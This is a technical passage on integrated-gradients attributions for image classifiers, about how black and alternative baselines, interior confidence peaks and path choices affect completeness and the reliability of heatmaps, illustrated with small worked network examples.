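The sampled positions should be closer together near black, where the curve can change within a few thousandths of α, and more points should be added around the highest value found. The photographs should be a random sample that includes uncertain and misclassified ones, with separate results for the predicted class and the correct label. A thousand photographs would be enough to estimate a share of 10% to within about two percentage points. To test whether black is responsible, one would repeat the measurement on the same photographs and networks with a few other baselines, including the tensor of zeros, and publish the exact pixel values of each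 baseline.

Suppose such a study found that confidence fell at some point along the path for 60% of photographs, but by more than 0.05 for only 2%. Confidence would then not rise steadily for most photographs, but an early climb followed by a plateau would still describe nearly all of them. If confidence instead fell by more than 0.05 for 30% of photographs, that description would be wrong for a large minority, and where confidence peaked would matter a great deal. The correlations that Choi and colleagues published are compatible with either result.

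## What an interior peak does to the attributions

The attributions still add up, a property called completeness, when confidence peaks between black and the photograph. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) claim otherwise in *UNI*, the preprint of their paper on unlearned baselines. They say completeness fails when confidence somewhere on the path is higher than at the image or lower than at the baseline, or when it drops from one point to a later one. The version published in 2025 omits this passage from its section on paths, but its captions still describe steadily rising paths as "preserving the completeness property", which suggests that other paths could lose it.

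### The attributions still add up

Completeness holds because the integral of a curve's slope is its end value minus its start value, whether the curve falls in between or not. The two-pixel network from earlier is enough to refute the claim. Its logit is

z = 8x₁ − 7.5 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)

and on the path from black to the image (1, 1) it climbs from 0 to 4.8 at α = 0.6, then falls to 2. The gradients for the two pixels are 8 and 0 before the turn and 0.5 and −7.5 after it. Both pixels change by 1 over the whole path, so each attribution is just the average gradient:

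| Stretch of the path | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 0.6 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| α from 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 | −3 | −2.8 |
| Whole path | 5 | −3 | 2 |

The attributions are 5 and −3, and their sum, 2, equals the logit at the image minus the logit at black. Completeness holds on each stretch of the path and on the whole path, despite the peak.

The same happens with confidence, which rises from 0.50 to 0.992 and ends at 0.88. The attributions are about 0.50 and −0.12, which add up to 0.38. The second pixel's attribution is about a quarter as large as the first's, compared with three fifths for the logit, because the softmax compresses changes near the top of its range.

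IG gives zero attribution to any pixel that doesn't affect the output, whatever the confidence curve looks like. A steady rise in confidence isn't needed for this either, though the preprint suggests it is.

### When a coarse sum misses the turn

Software approximates the integral with a sum over m points, though, and a sharp turn between two of them can make the sum wrong. In the two-pixel example, four equally spaced points give attributions of 4.25 and −3.75, which add up to 0.5 instead of 2. Sixteen points give a total of 1.44. Five or fifteen points happen to give exactly 2 because one of them falls on the turn. The most defensible version of the preprint's claim is that completeness fails for the approximation, a failure remedied by using more points.

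For a smooth curve g, the gap is limited by how sharply the curve bends. If S_m is the sum of the approximate attributions, then

|S_m − (g(1) − g(0))| ≤ M / (2m)

where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative g''. Choi and colleagues derive a similar bound for single pixels, and use it to argue for paths with little curvature. They define M without the absolute value, however, and that goes wrong at just the place that matters here, because the second derivative at a smooth peak is normally negative. The curve 3α − 2α², which peaks at α = 0.75, has a second derivative of −4 everywhere, so their M would be −4 and the size of the error would have to be less than a negative number. With M = 4 the bound is 2/m, which is also the exact error. Fifteen points give a total of 0.87 instead of 1.

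The error bound depends on how much the curve bends, not on whether it falls, so a curve that never falls can have a much larger error than one that does. The earlier one-pixel output 1 − ReLU(1 − 10x) climbs from 0 to 1 by x = 0.1 and then stays flat. For an image with x = 1, five sample points all land on the flat part, where the gradient is 0, so the attributions total 0 instead of 1.

At least the completeness check catches that error. A peak can hide one. Consider the score

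h = min(1, 50x₁) − min(1, max(0, 50x₂ − 1))

for the image (1, 1). On the path from black, the first pixel raises the score from 0 to 1 by α = 0.02, the second brings it back to 0 by α = 0.04, and nothing changes after that. The exact attributions are 1 and −1. With twenty equally spaced points, the first lies at α = 0.05, all the gradients are zero, and both attributions come out as 0. They add up to the correct total of 0, so a user who runs the completeness check sees no problem and concludes that neither pixel matters.

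This seems a more serious practical worry than the one in the preprint. The completeness check compares the sum of the attributions with the net change in output, so it can't detect a rise and fall of equal size that the sampling missed. A safer check is to double m and see whether the individual attributions change. This also fails if both sets of points miss the spike, as ten and twenty points do here, so it helps to put some points very close to black.

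A peak also makes the relative error look worse. With sixteen points, the two-pixel total is off by 0.56, which is 28% of the net change of 2 but only 7% of the logit's total movement of 7.6, up and down. Getting within 5% of the net change, as is usually advised, therefore takes more points for a curve with a large peak than for a steady curve that bends equally sharply.

### What the axioms require of a baseline

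Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms, after they and other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. In their set-up the baseline can be any permitted input, which for photographs means any image with valid pixel values. Their axioms don't require it to have a low score or to lack features. They also don't rule out an interior peak, because none of them requires the output to rise along the straight path.

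One axiom, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call non-decreasing positivity, does concern rising outputs, but it is easy to mistake for the condition that Choi and colleagues want. If the output never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the image, then no attribution may be negative. On a monotone path, every pixel moves only towards its final value, though the pixels can move at different times. The straight path is only one such path, so the premise is far stronger than confidence rising steadily along it.

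The score 2x₁ − x₂ rises steadily from 0 to 1 on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), yet its IG attributions are 2 and −1. This doesn't violate the axiom, because on a path that brightens the second pixel first, the score falls to −1 before rising. A peak in the confidence curve also makes the axiom's premise false, so the axiom doesn't apply and a peak can't make IG violate it.

Zero appears in one of the axioms, proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, as when a return depends only on the total amount invested, then with a baseline of zero each input's attribution must be proportional to its value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models. Proportionality also doesn't justify a black baseline, because another axiom in the same set requires the attributions to stay the same when an input's units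 change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and such a change can move the zero to any value.

The axioms also require zero credit for any pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the image, whichever baseline one picks. So they select the method once someone has fixed the baseline, but they don't determine which baseline to use. People want a featureless baseline because of how they want to interpret the attributions, and an interior peak can make that interpretation misleading.

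### Rises and falls that cancel

People tend to read an attribution of 0.20 as "this pixel contributed 0.20 of the evidence that took the network from nothing to its prediction", which works best if the output only rises and every pixel helps. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel's share of the net change is 250% and the second's is −150%, so neither share makes sense as a part of a whole.

In that example the cancellation is between pixels, so the opposite signs at least warn the reader. Cancellation within a pixel leaves no trace. Let the score be

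F = 4s(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂

and take the image (0.6, 0.4). On the path from black, s grows from 0 to 1, and the score climbs to 1 at the halfway point and drops back to 0. Each pixel's gradient is positive on the first half and equally negative on the second, so both attributions are exactly 0. The model depends heavily on both pixels, however. Turning either one black raises the score from 0 to 0.96.

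This case is extreme, since people rarely explain a class whose score is no higher for the image than for black. Partial cancellation works the same way but is harder to notice. If a pixel contributes 0.30 before the peak and −0.25 after it, the heatmap shows a faint 0.05, the same as for a pixel that contributes 0.05 with no cancellation.

The remedy takes almost no extra computation, because the software already has the gradients at every point. It can add them up separately for the stretches where the output rises and where it falls, as in the table above. This gives two heatmaps, one showing each pixel's contribution to the rise and the other its contribution to the fall. The values in each heatmap add up to the total change in output over the corresponding stretches. In the last example, the two pixels would get 0.6 and 0.4 for the rise and −0.6 and −0.4 for the fall.

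Attributions can also mislead when the path has no interior peak. Choi and colleagues write that a negative attribution means that removing the pixel would increase the class's probability. The score F = x₂(2x₁² − 1) is a counterexample. For the image (1, 1) and a black baseline, the score dips to −0.27 along the path and ends at 1. The attributions are 1.33 and −0.33, so the second pixel seems to count against the class, but blackening it lowers the score from 1 to 0.

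The sign of the second pixel's attribution is misleading because the pixel's gradient is negative while the image is dim and positive when it is bright. This can happen with or without an extremum. For example, if we add x₁ to the score, the dip disappears and the curve becomes 2α³, which rises all the way. The second pixel's attribution is still −0.33, even though blackening the pixel still lowers the score by 1.

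### The fall as real behaviour

A defender of IG could reply that the method should record this drop, because the network does become less confident as the photograph brightens past the peak. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's reading of completeness supports this. They take the sign of an attribution to indicate whether the input contributed to an increase or a decrease in the output, so a fall in the output should produce negative contributions.

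The reply holds up well for the two-pixel network, as we can check with Shapley's rule, which needs no dimmed images. The logit is 0 for (0, 0), 8 for (1, 0), 0 for (0, 1) and 2 for (1, 1). The first pixel adds 8 when switched on first and 2 when switched on second, an average of 5. The second pixel adds 0 or −6, an average of −3. IG gives the same attributions. The two methods don't agree in general, and they do here because the hidden unit treats both pixels alike. Still, the agreement shows that the −3 is not an artefact of passing through half-lit images, and that the second pixel is evidence against the class when both are bright.

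The score h, which spikes near black, is a harder case for the defender. IG and Shapley's rule both give its pixels 1 and −1, so the attributions are correct relative to a black image. But the network stops responding to either pixel once it is brighter than 0.04. If we start the path from a uniform grey of 0.05, which hardly anyone could tell from black, both attributions become 0. The original attributions do reflect the network's behaviour, but only on images so dark that they would rarely come up in use.

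The reply succeeds as a defence of the arithmetic, but how well it defends the explanation depends on where confidence falls. Between α = 0.6 and α = 1, the images look like ordinary, slightly underexposed photographs, so if confidence falls there, a user would probably want to know which pixels caused it. A fall below α = 0.05 reflects the choice of black as the baseline more than the photograph. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the heatmap alone, but they can from the confidence curve, so anyone who publishes the heatmap should include the curve.

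Even when the reply is right, the sum of the attributions is the evidence for the class minus the evidence against it. Suppose the curve overshoots because a bright background counts against the class. The negative attributions on the background are then correct, but a reader who takes the sum for the total evidence in favor of the class will underestimate how strongly the network responded to the object.

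### Valid path features

*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* approaches counter-intuitive attributions through the gradients of individual pixels instead of the confidence curve. As Choi and colleagues restate its definition in their preprint, a pixel's value at some point on the path is a valid path feature if it passes two tests:

1. The pixel's gradient has the same sign there as at the image.
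2. The pixel's gradient is larger in absolute value at the image than it is there.

The preprint claims that any path of steadily increasing confidence passes both tests, because confidence is highest at the image. But the second test concerns the slope, and a curve can be almost flat at its highest point.

For a model with one pixel and confidence σ(10x − 3), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}), confidence rises steadily from 0.05 at black to 0.999 at x = 1. The gradient is 0.45 at black, peaks at 2.5 at x = 0.3, and falls to about 0.009 at the image, so the pixel fails the second test everywhere on the path. A steady rise in confidence therefore doesn't imply validity. The version published in 2025 keeps only the first test, which the two-pixel score with changing signs showed is unreliable.

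For a single pixel, the second test requires the output to be steepest at the image. Any curve that levels off before the image therefore fails, even though Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG for such saturated curves. A linear model also fails, because its gradients are equal everywhere and the test requires the gradient at the image to be strictly larger. Allowing equality would let the linear model pass, but saturated curves would still fail.

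A reversed test, requiring the gradient on the path to be larger than the gradient at the image, would also fail some steadily rising curves. The curve σ(10x − 3) would then pass everywhere, but the output x², which also rises steadily from black to white, would fail everywhere because its gradient, 2x, is largest at the image.

Nor does validity imply a steady rise. Take

F = 2x₁³ − x₂²

with the image (1, 1) and a black baseline. At position α the gradients are 6α² and −2α. Between black and the image, both keep the signs they have at the image, and both are smaller there than at the image, so every path feature strictly between the two ends is valid. The score on the path is 2α³ − α², which first falls to −0.037 at α = 1/3 and then rises to 1. The curve has an interior minimum, lower than the score at black, and not one invalid feature along the way. Extrema and invalid features are thus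 separate problems, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

One could still use the tests to discard gradients from invalid points before averaging, but this breaks completeness unless the discarded terms sum to zero. In the two-pixel network, if the second test allows equality, only the stretch after α = 0.6 is valid for either pixel. The filtered attributions are 0.2 and −3, which sum to −2.8, although the logit is 2 higher at the image than at black. Rescaling them to sum to 2 would make things worse, because the factor, 2/(−2.8), is negative. Both signs would flip, and the second pixel would get 2.14, as if it were the main evidence for the class.

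The filter fails here because it keeps only the gradients that resemble the one at the image. That gradient is an unreliable guide to what mattered, which is the main reason to integrate along a path.

### Weak dependence

Another worry is that long paths bring in behaviour from parts of the input space unrelated to the image. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) makes this precise for piecewise-linear networks with a property called weak dependence. A piecewise-linear network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. An explanation satisfies weak dependence if it depends only on the weights and constant of the region containing the image, and not on where in that region the image lies.

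The plain gradient has this property, since it equals the region's weights. IG from black generally doesn't. The images (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 1) both lie in the region where the hidden unit of the two-pixel network is active, but their attributions differ a lot:

| Image | Gradient at the image | Average gradient from black | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.5 and −7.5 | 6.93 and −1.07 | 4.85 and −0.75 |
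| (1, 1) | 0.5 and −7.5 | 5 and −3 | 5 and −3 |

The network applies the same weights to both images. The averages differ because the unit is inactive along six sevenths of the dimmer image's path and three fifths of the brighter image's path.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that an explanation can't in general have both weak dependence and completeness, where completeness means, roughly, that you can work out the output from the image and the explanation. This is because, with D pixels, a region has D weights and one constant, but a heatmap has only D numbers. Two regions can have the same weights but different constants. A heatmap that shows the weights will then be the same for both, so you can't work out the output from it and the image.

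There is an exception, which Choi and colleagues cite in support of their own method. If the baseline lies in the same region as the image, the two properties are compatible. The average gradient then equals the region's weights w, and

F(x) = F(x') + Σ_i w_i (x_i − x'_i)

so the output at the baseline supplies the missing number. A bias-free network on the path from the zero tensor is a limiting case, since no unit switches on or off along the way.

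The exception also links weak dependence to peaks. Within one region, the logit changes linearly along the path, so it can't have an interior peak or trough. A peak in the logit therefore proves that the path has crossed into another region. A path can also cross a boundary without a peak, as when the logit rises and then levels off. A peak in confidence doesn't prove a crossing, because the runner-up class's confidence in a bias-free network can peak while the path stays in one region. For an ordinary classifier with many thousands of units, a path from black to a photograph probably crosses many boundaries, so weak dependence would fail for nearly every photograph, including those whose confidence never falls.

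One alternative to black is a baseline near the image. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach, sampling references from the local distribution around the input. But a nearby baseline isn't necessarily in the same region as the image, and a baseline in the same region can still have features. In the two-pixel network, (0.65, 0.65) is in the same region as (1, 1), so weak dependence and completeness both hold. But its logit is 4.45, more than twice the image's 2, and the attributions from it are 0.18 and −2.63. These correctly explain why the image scores lower than its slightly darker copy, but they explain very little about why the network chose this class.

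## Baselines and paths proposed in place of black

Without a black baseline, one needs another way to represent the absence of features. One can use a different image, fit an image to the network and the photograph, or change the path between the baseline and the photograph. Each option relies on its own assumptions, and some proposals define absence in incompatible ways.

### Other fixed and random images

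The simplest replacement is a white image, but it gives no credit to white pixels, just as black gives none to black pixels. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, list XRAI as a method that uses black and white baselines together. In the earlier model with the score x₁(1 − x₂), black gives all the credit to the bright pixel and white gives it all to the dark one, so averaging the two results gives each pixel 0.5. It is less clear what to do for photographs in general. Sturmfels and colleagues ask in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* which colours one should average over and why.

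Sturmfels and colleagues compare four baselines that aren't a constant colour. One of them, the maximum distance baseline, sets each pixel to the value farthest from its value in the photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.80 becomes 0 and a pixel of 0.20 becomes 1. Every pixel then changes by at least 0.5 along the path, so none is left out of the heatmap for matching the baseline. But this baseline looks like a high-contrast negative of the photograph, and they object that it contains a lot of information about the original.

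The path from this baseline can also reverse the contrast between pixels. The two pixels in the example start with their contrast reversed and become equally bright at α = 0.625, so the edge between them has its normal direction only over the last 37.5% of the path. Two pixels that look the same can also get attributions with opposite signs if they are on either side of mid-grey. A pixel of 0.49 starts at 1 and a pixel of 0.51 starts at 0, so their attributions have opposite signs if their average gradients are the same.

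The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so absence means a lack of detail. This matches how people think of missing information in a picture. Its blind spot is any pixel that resembles its neighbours. In their tests, Sturmfels and colleagues used a blur with a width of 20 pixels. For a pixel in a large black area whose edge is 60 pixels away, only about 0.1% of the weight falls outside the area, so the pixel stays black and gets almost no credit. Blur therefore wouldn't rescue the middle of a large black whale. Choi and colleagues show the same weakness from the other side, with photographs that are already blurry. Blurring them again changes little, and the heatmaps lose the object. (Blur IG, a separate method, doesn't follow a straight line from the blurred image but passes through less and less blurred copies of the photograph.)

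The uniform baseline draws every pixel value at random from the valid range, so which pixels receive little credit depends on the draw. A value of 0.50, for example, has a 10% chance of getting a baseline value within 0.05 of it, and would then receive little credit. The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph itself. If the noise is weak, the object stays visible. If it is very strong, the result approaches the uniform baseline, because Sturmfels and colleagues cut off values outside the valid range. In both baselines the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are related. Choi and colleagues add that on noisy photographs, a noise baseline gives erratic scores to adjacent pixels of the same object.

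### Expected gradients

The obvious remedy for bad luck is to draw many baselines and average the attributions. This also changes what absence means. A pixel is no longer absent because it has a particular value, but because its value is unknown and could be anything from some distribution D. Expected gradients writes this as

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i]

where E is the average over baselines x' drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, the software draws k baselines and k positions and computes

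EG_i(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ_j (x_i − x'_i^j) × ∂F(x'^j + α^j(x − x'^j))/∂x_i

Each sample costs one gradient, since it pairs one baseline with one position instead of covering a whole path.

The remaining choice is D, for which Sturmfels and colleagues discuss the training images as a theoretically motivated option, though they don't name any baseline as the best. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so using that distribution for missing pixels adds no new assumption about the data. The attributions then add up to F(x) minus the average output over the training images. For an accurate network with equally common classes, the average confidence in any class is about 0.001 with 1,000 classes and about 0.5 with two, so in the two-class case the attributions for a confident prediction add up to only about half of the confidence.

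Sturmfels and colleagues present slower convergence as the price of avoiding colour-blindness. The cure is only partial, though. In a linear model, where pixel i has the weight w_i, the formula reduces to

EG_i(x) = w_i × (x_i − E[x'_i])

which is the attribution from a single baseline, the average image. A pixel that matches the average gets nothing, just as a black pixel gets nothing from black. The table gives the average difference x_i − x'_i for three pixels, assuming that the training images have a mean intensity of 0.45 at every pixel:

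| Baseline | Black pixel | Mid-grey pixel | White pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Blur, deep inside a uniform area | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise, averaged | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise, averaged, no cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training images, averaged | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The Gaussian row is the most surprising because the noisy baselines average out to the photograph, so a linear model gets an attribution of zero for every pixel, however heavily it weights that pixel. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the baseline, so a pixel whose average difference from the baseline is zero can still receive credit. This weakens the blind spot, but we can't assume that it disappears.

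In the artificial digits with a patch that encodes the label, IG from black gives the patch of a 0 no attribution because that patch is black. Expected gradients uses training images as baselines. The patch of a 0 differs from their average patch by −0.5, but the patches of a 4 and a 5 differ from it by only −0.06 and 0.06. If the network were linear in the patch, expected gradients would therefore give it almost no attribution in fours and fives. However, the heatmaps that Sturmfels and colleagues show do highlight the patch.

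Training images used as baselines are also full of features. If the image is a photograph of a boat and the baseline is a photograph of a cat, the halfway point is a double exposure of the two, and confidence in "boat" needn't rise steadily along the path from cat to boat. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that such mixtures don't belong to the training distribution. The claim is only that averaging over many baselines represents not knowing the image. That is a reasonable definition of absence, but it differs from an empty picture.

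### A baseline that keeps the output

Tan fits the maximum entropy baseline to the network alone. Other researchers fit a baseline to both the network and the photograph. Akhtar and Jalwana, in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, look for an image x' that meets two conditions:

- Its logits are nearly the same as the photograph's, z(x') ≈ z(x).
- Every pixel differs from its original value by at least δ, so |x_i − x'_i| ≥ δ for all i.

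A search for such an image can start from an altered copy of the photograph and change its pixels to shrink the gap between the logits. If a pixel comes within δ of its original value, the search moves it back outside that range.

The second condition addresses the problem of dark pixels, because the factor x_i − x'_i can't be zero for a pixel of any colour. The first condition is harder to reconcile with a featureless baseline, because the network responds to x' almost exactly as it does to the photograph. The rationale for the first condition is weak dependence. Choi and colleagues, who match outputs in a different way, explain that matching is meant to make the baseline use the same linear weights as the photograph, which would put both images in the same region.

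Similar logits don't guarantee this. In the two-pixel network from earlier, with the logit 8x₁ − 7.5 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.2), the images (0.25, 0.25) and (1, 1) both have a logit of 2, and each pixel differs by 0.75. But the hidden unit is inactive for the first image and active for the second, so they lie in different regions. IG from (0.25, 0.25) to (1, 1) attributes 3 to the first pixel and −3 to the second, and the logit rises to 4.8 along the path before falling back to 2.

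This example shows two general consequences of using a baseline with nearly the same output as the image. By completeness, the attributions sum to almost zero, so they can't account for the network's confidence in the class. And if confidence on the path leaves the narrow range between its two end values, it has to turn back, which creates an interior extremum. Choi and colleagues cite Akhtar and Jalwana for the objection to extrema under a black baseline and want confidence to rise along the path, but it can barely increase from start to end when the baseline has the photograph's own logits.

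The two conditions don't determine even the signs of the attributions. Take the logit 3x₁ − 4x₂, the image (0.90, 0.10) and δ = 0.05. The baselines (0.82, 0.04) and (0.98, 0.16) both give a logit of exactly 2.3, the same as the image. The first gives attributions of 0.24 and −0.24, and the second gives −0.24 and 0.24. A usable method therefore needs a rule for choosing or combining such paths. Akhtar and Jalwana propose a way of integrating attributions over paths, which they designed to conform to the game-theoretic origins of the method.

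### A baseline that lowers the output

Choi and colleagues propose UNI, a three-stage method that searches for a baseline on which the network has lost its confidence in the class. They take the idea from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained network.

1. **Unlearn the photograph.** Training lowers the loss L by adjusting the weights θ. UNI takes one step in the direction that raises the loss on this photograph most steeply: θ̂ = θ + η ∇_θ L / ‖∇_θ L‖, with η = 1. The copy of the network with the weights θ̂ should be less confident about the photograph.
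2. **Match the unlearned output.** UNI returns to the original weights and looks for a small perturbation u, so that the original network responds to x + u as the unlearned copy responds to x. It takes ten gradient steps of size 0.1 and after each one rescales u to a length of ε = 0.25.
3. **Integrate.** The baseline is x' = x + u, and ordinary IG follows the straight path from it to x in the original network, with 15 points.

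The mismatch in the second stage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

where q_k is the unlearned copy's confidence in class k for the photograph and p_k is the original network's confidence for the perturbed image. Suppose there are two classes and the unlearned copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, while the original network gives the photograph 0.9 and 0.1. The mismatch starts at 1.36. If the perturbation brings the original network's confidences to 0.3 and 0.7, it falls to 0.03.

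UNI matches the confidences of all classes, not just the class being explained. Choi and colleagues motivate this with a toy model that sums three bell-shaped functions. Four points match the total output after unlearning, and the limit on distance rules out two of them. At one of the remaining two, other data points' bells still contribute to the total. Matching each bell's output separately leads the search to the other, better point.

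Choi and colleagues' algorithm rescales every perturbation to a length of exactly ε, although they call ε a budget, which suggests an upper limit. With ε = 0.25, the algorithm would lengthen a perturbation of length 0.1 to 0.25 even if it already matched the unlearned output perfectly.

That is a very short distance. In a photograph with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, spreading a distance of 0.25 evenly changes each value by 0.00064, about a sixth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The search could also concentrate the change, for instance by moving 100 values by 0.025 each, but it couldn't cover an object of any significant size. A photograph with a mean intensity of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25 is about 200 away from black, or 800 times as far.

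UNI thus defines absence differently from Akhtar and Jalwana's baseline. Akhtar and Jalwana change every pixel but keep the network's output, whereas Choi and colleagues' UNI removes most of the confidence while barely changing the pixels. An image that perfectly satisfied one definition would fail the other, so it is risky to cite one proposal in support of the other, even where both aim for weak dependence.

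### Can a near-copy be featureless?

Choi and colleagues compared their baselines with the original images. On six networks, confidence fell by between 70% (ViT-B-16) and 95% (ConvNeXt-T). They also report LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images by comparing the activations they produce in another network. Identical images have a distance of zero. The average distances were between 0.014 and 0.025 with one comparison network and at most 0.004 with another. These distances are small, so a person looking at the baseline for a photograph of a boat still sees the boat.

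They present these figures as evidence that UNI finds unlearned baselines suited to each network. The figures also fit the usual description of an adversarial example, an image with a tiny perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues had already rejected such images as baselines, using the example of the doctored microscope. Zhuo and Ge consider adversarial baselines related to the photograph but usually unrealistic.

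The model often retains some confidence on the baseline too. If a ResNet-18 gives the photograph a confidence of 0.90 and this falls by the average of 82% on the baseline, about 0.16 remains, so the attributions add up to about 0.74.

The closeness also gives UNI its advantage in the monotonicity scores, and we can work out how large this advantage is. For a smooth confidence curve g, the slope satisfies

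g'(α) ≥ g(1) − g(0) − M

where M is the largest absolute value of g''. Confidence therefore rises throughout whenever M is smaller than the total rise. M grows with the square of the path's length, because if the output bends at most by κ per unit of distance squared, a path of length d has M ≤ κd². For the same total rise, the path from black would need an output that bends 800², or 640,000, times less sharply to get the same guarantee. UNI's high monotonicity scores are thus largely a result of how it chooses the path and are weak evidence that the baseline lacks features. A fairer test would compare it with an ordinary adversarial perturbation of the same length. Choi and colleagues include a rival called Adversarial Gradient Integration in their benchmarks, but not in their comparison of monotonicity.

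They would reply that the method is meant to keep the baseline close to the photograph. They argue that a path should show a smooth transition from the absence of features to their presence, which they think is impossible if its ends are too far apart. They also consider limiting the distance an obvious way to encourage the baseline to lie in the photograph's region, where weak dependence and completeness are compatible. They call the baseline featureless only with respect to a particular task, network and image, so the boat that a person can still see in it doesn't matter if the aim is to explain the network.

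This is a good reply to the complaint about what people see. An image can look empty to a person and still be informative for a network, as we found earlier, and the reverse should be possible too. But the argument justifies a short path without showing that the start of the path lacks features, because a low score can come from evidence for another class, and UNI doesn't test for that separately.

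Weak dependence also has a cost that we can calculate. Return to the logit 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the image (0.90, 0.10), with a second class whose logit is always zero. For this network, a search that starts from the photograph moves straight down the gradient (3, −4). With a length of 0.25, it lowers the first pixel by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.20, so the baseline is (0.75, 0.30). The attributions of the logit are:

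| Baseline | First pixel (0.90) | Second pixel (0.10) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.70 | −0.40 | 2.30 |
| Fitted, at distance 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The fitted baseline removes the bias against dark pixels. The second pixel supports the class by being dark, since brightening it would lower the logit, and it now gets most of the attribution. But the image (0.60, 0.30) would get the same attributions, because they no longer depend on the pixel values. They are proportional to the squared weights, 9 and 16, so they show which pixels the network is most sensitive to, much like a plain saliency map, rather than how much the actual values contributed.

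In a real network, the path may leave the saturated stretch near the photograph, so UNI can still include gradients that a saliency map misses. But the better UNI keeps its path within one region, the closer it comes to the local explanation that IG was designed to replace.

### A different path from black

Kapishnikov and colleagues keep the black baseline and change the path. They want to avoid large gradients at pixels that have nothing to do with the prediction, so ideally they would choose the path γ that minimises

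N = Σ_i ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂γ_i × dγ_i/dα| dα

N adds up the sizes of every pixel's contributions, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. It can't be smaller than the size of the net change in output, and equals it only if all contributions have the same sign. If the photograph scores higher than black, a path that reached this minimum would have a steadily rising output and no negative attributions.

Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so their method, Guided IG, builds a path step by step. At each step it computes the gradient, selects the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients among those that haven't yet reached their values in the photograph, and moves only those pixels towards their values. The path ends when every pixel has reached its value. Completeness still holds, because it holds on any sufficiently smooth path. But each step depends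 on the one before, so the software can't compute the points for one photograph in parallel.

Consider the two-pixel network again, with the image (1, 1). At black the gradients are 8 and 0, so Guided IG brightens the second pixel first. The hidden unit stays silent because the sum of the pixels never exceeds 1, and the logit stays at 0. Then the first pixel rises. It adds 1.6 before the hidden unit switches on and 0.4 after that:

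| Path from black | Attributions | Highest logit on the path | Logit at the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 and −3 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Guided IG | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

The peak is gone, although the network, the image and the black baseline are the same. An interior peak therefore depends on the path as well as the baseline, so finding one on the straight line doesn't show that black contains features.

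Guided IG removes the peak, but a steadily rising curve can come from a worse explanation. Here, turning the second pixel black would raise the logit from 2 to 8, so the pixel is strong evidence against the class, yet Guided IG gives it zero attribution.

The step-by-step rule doesn't guarantee a rising curve, and Choi and colleagues measured low monotonicity scores for Guided IG. Guided IG doesn't help with dark pixels either. Each pixel changes only from its baseline value to its value in the photograph, so with a black baseline, a black pixel never changes and its attribution is still exactly zero.

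The images along the way are also less natural than dimmed photographs, because some pixels have reached full brightness while others are still black. To limit how far the path strays from the training data, Kapishnikov and colleagues offer anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path has to pass through. They use K anchors to split the line into K + 1 segments and run Guided IG on each. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary IG, and the user has to choose how many.

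### A path towards another class

Zhuo and Ge object that black is unrelated to the photograph and belongs to no realistic class. Their method, IG², is designed to explain why the network classifies a photograph as one class, such as Doberman, rather than another. The user supplies a reference photograph of another class and selects a network layer, normally the last one before the logits.

IG² then works backwards from the photograph. At each step, it changes the pixels by a fixed-length step, using the gradient to reduce the distance between the current image's activations and those of the reference. The images visited form the path, and the last one is the baseline. To get a pixel's attribution, IG² multiplies the gradient of the class score at each image by the pixel's change in that step, then adds up the results. Because the activations determine how each pixel changes, a black pixel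 can change and receive attribution.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the advantage with the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) and the input (3, 3). On the straight path from zero, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG gives all 3 units of output to x₁. With (0, 0) as the reference, IG² arrives at the baseline (0, 1) and gives x₂ some credit. We can work out the amounts for small steps. The path first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, which removes 1 unit of output. It then lowers both inputs together until the output is 0, and they share the remaining 2 units equally, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 1. Shapley's rule, with zeros for absent inputs, gives the same attributions, which supports their view that the straight path overlooks x₂.

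They make a similar case with handwritten digits. The empty space at the top left of a 1, where a 7 has its bar, distinguishes the two digits. When they shifted the 1 within the image, the area that IG² highlighted moved with it. Expected gradients, with sevens as baselines, compared the pixels position by position and highlighted areas that had little to do with the shifted digit.

In IG², absence means having network activations similar to those of the chosen reference, so the heatmap depends on that reference. Comparing a Doberman with a cat may give a quite different heatmap from comparing it with a car, and each can be correct for its own comparison. Zhuo and Ge also maintain that their baseline stays close to realistic images of the other class. The search doesn't enforce this, because it constrains only the activations, and quite different images can have similar activations. Two detectors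 accepted black images as ordinary ImageNet inputs, which is a reason not to infer realism from activations.

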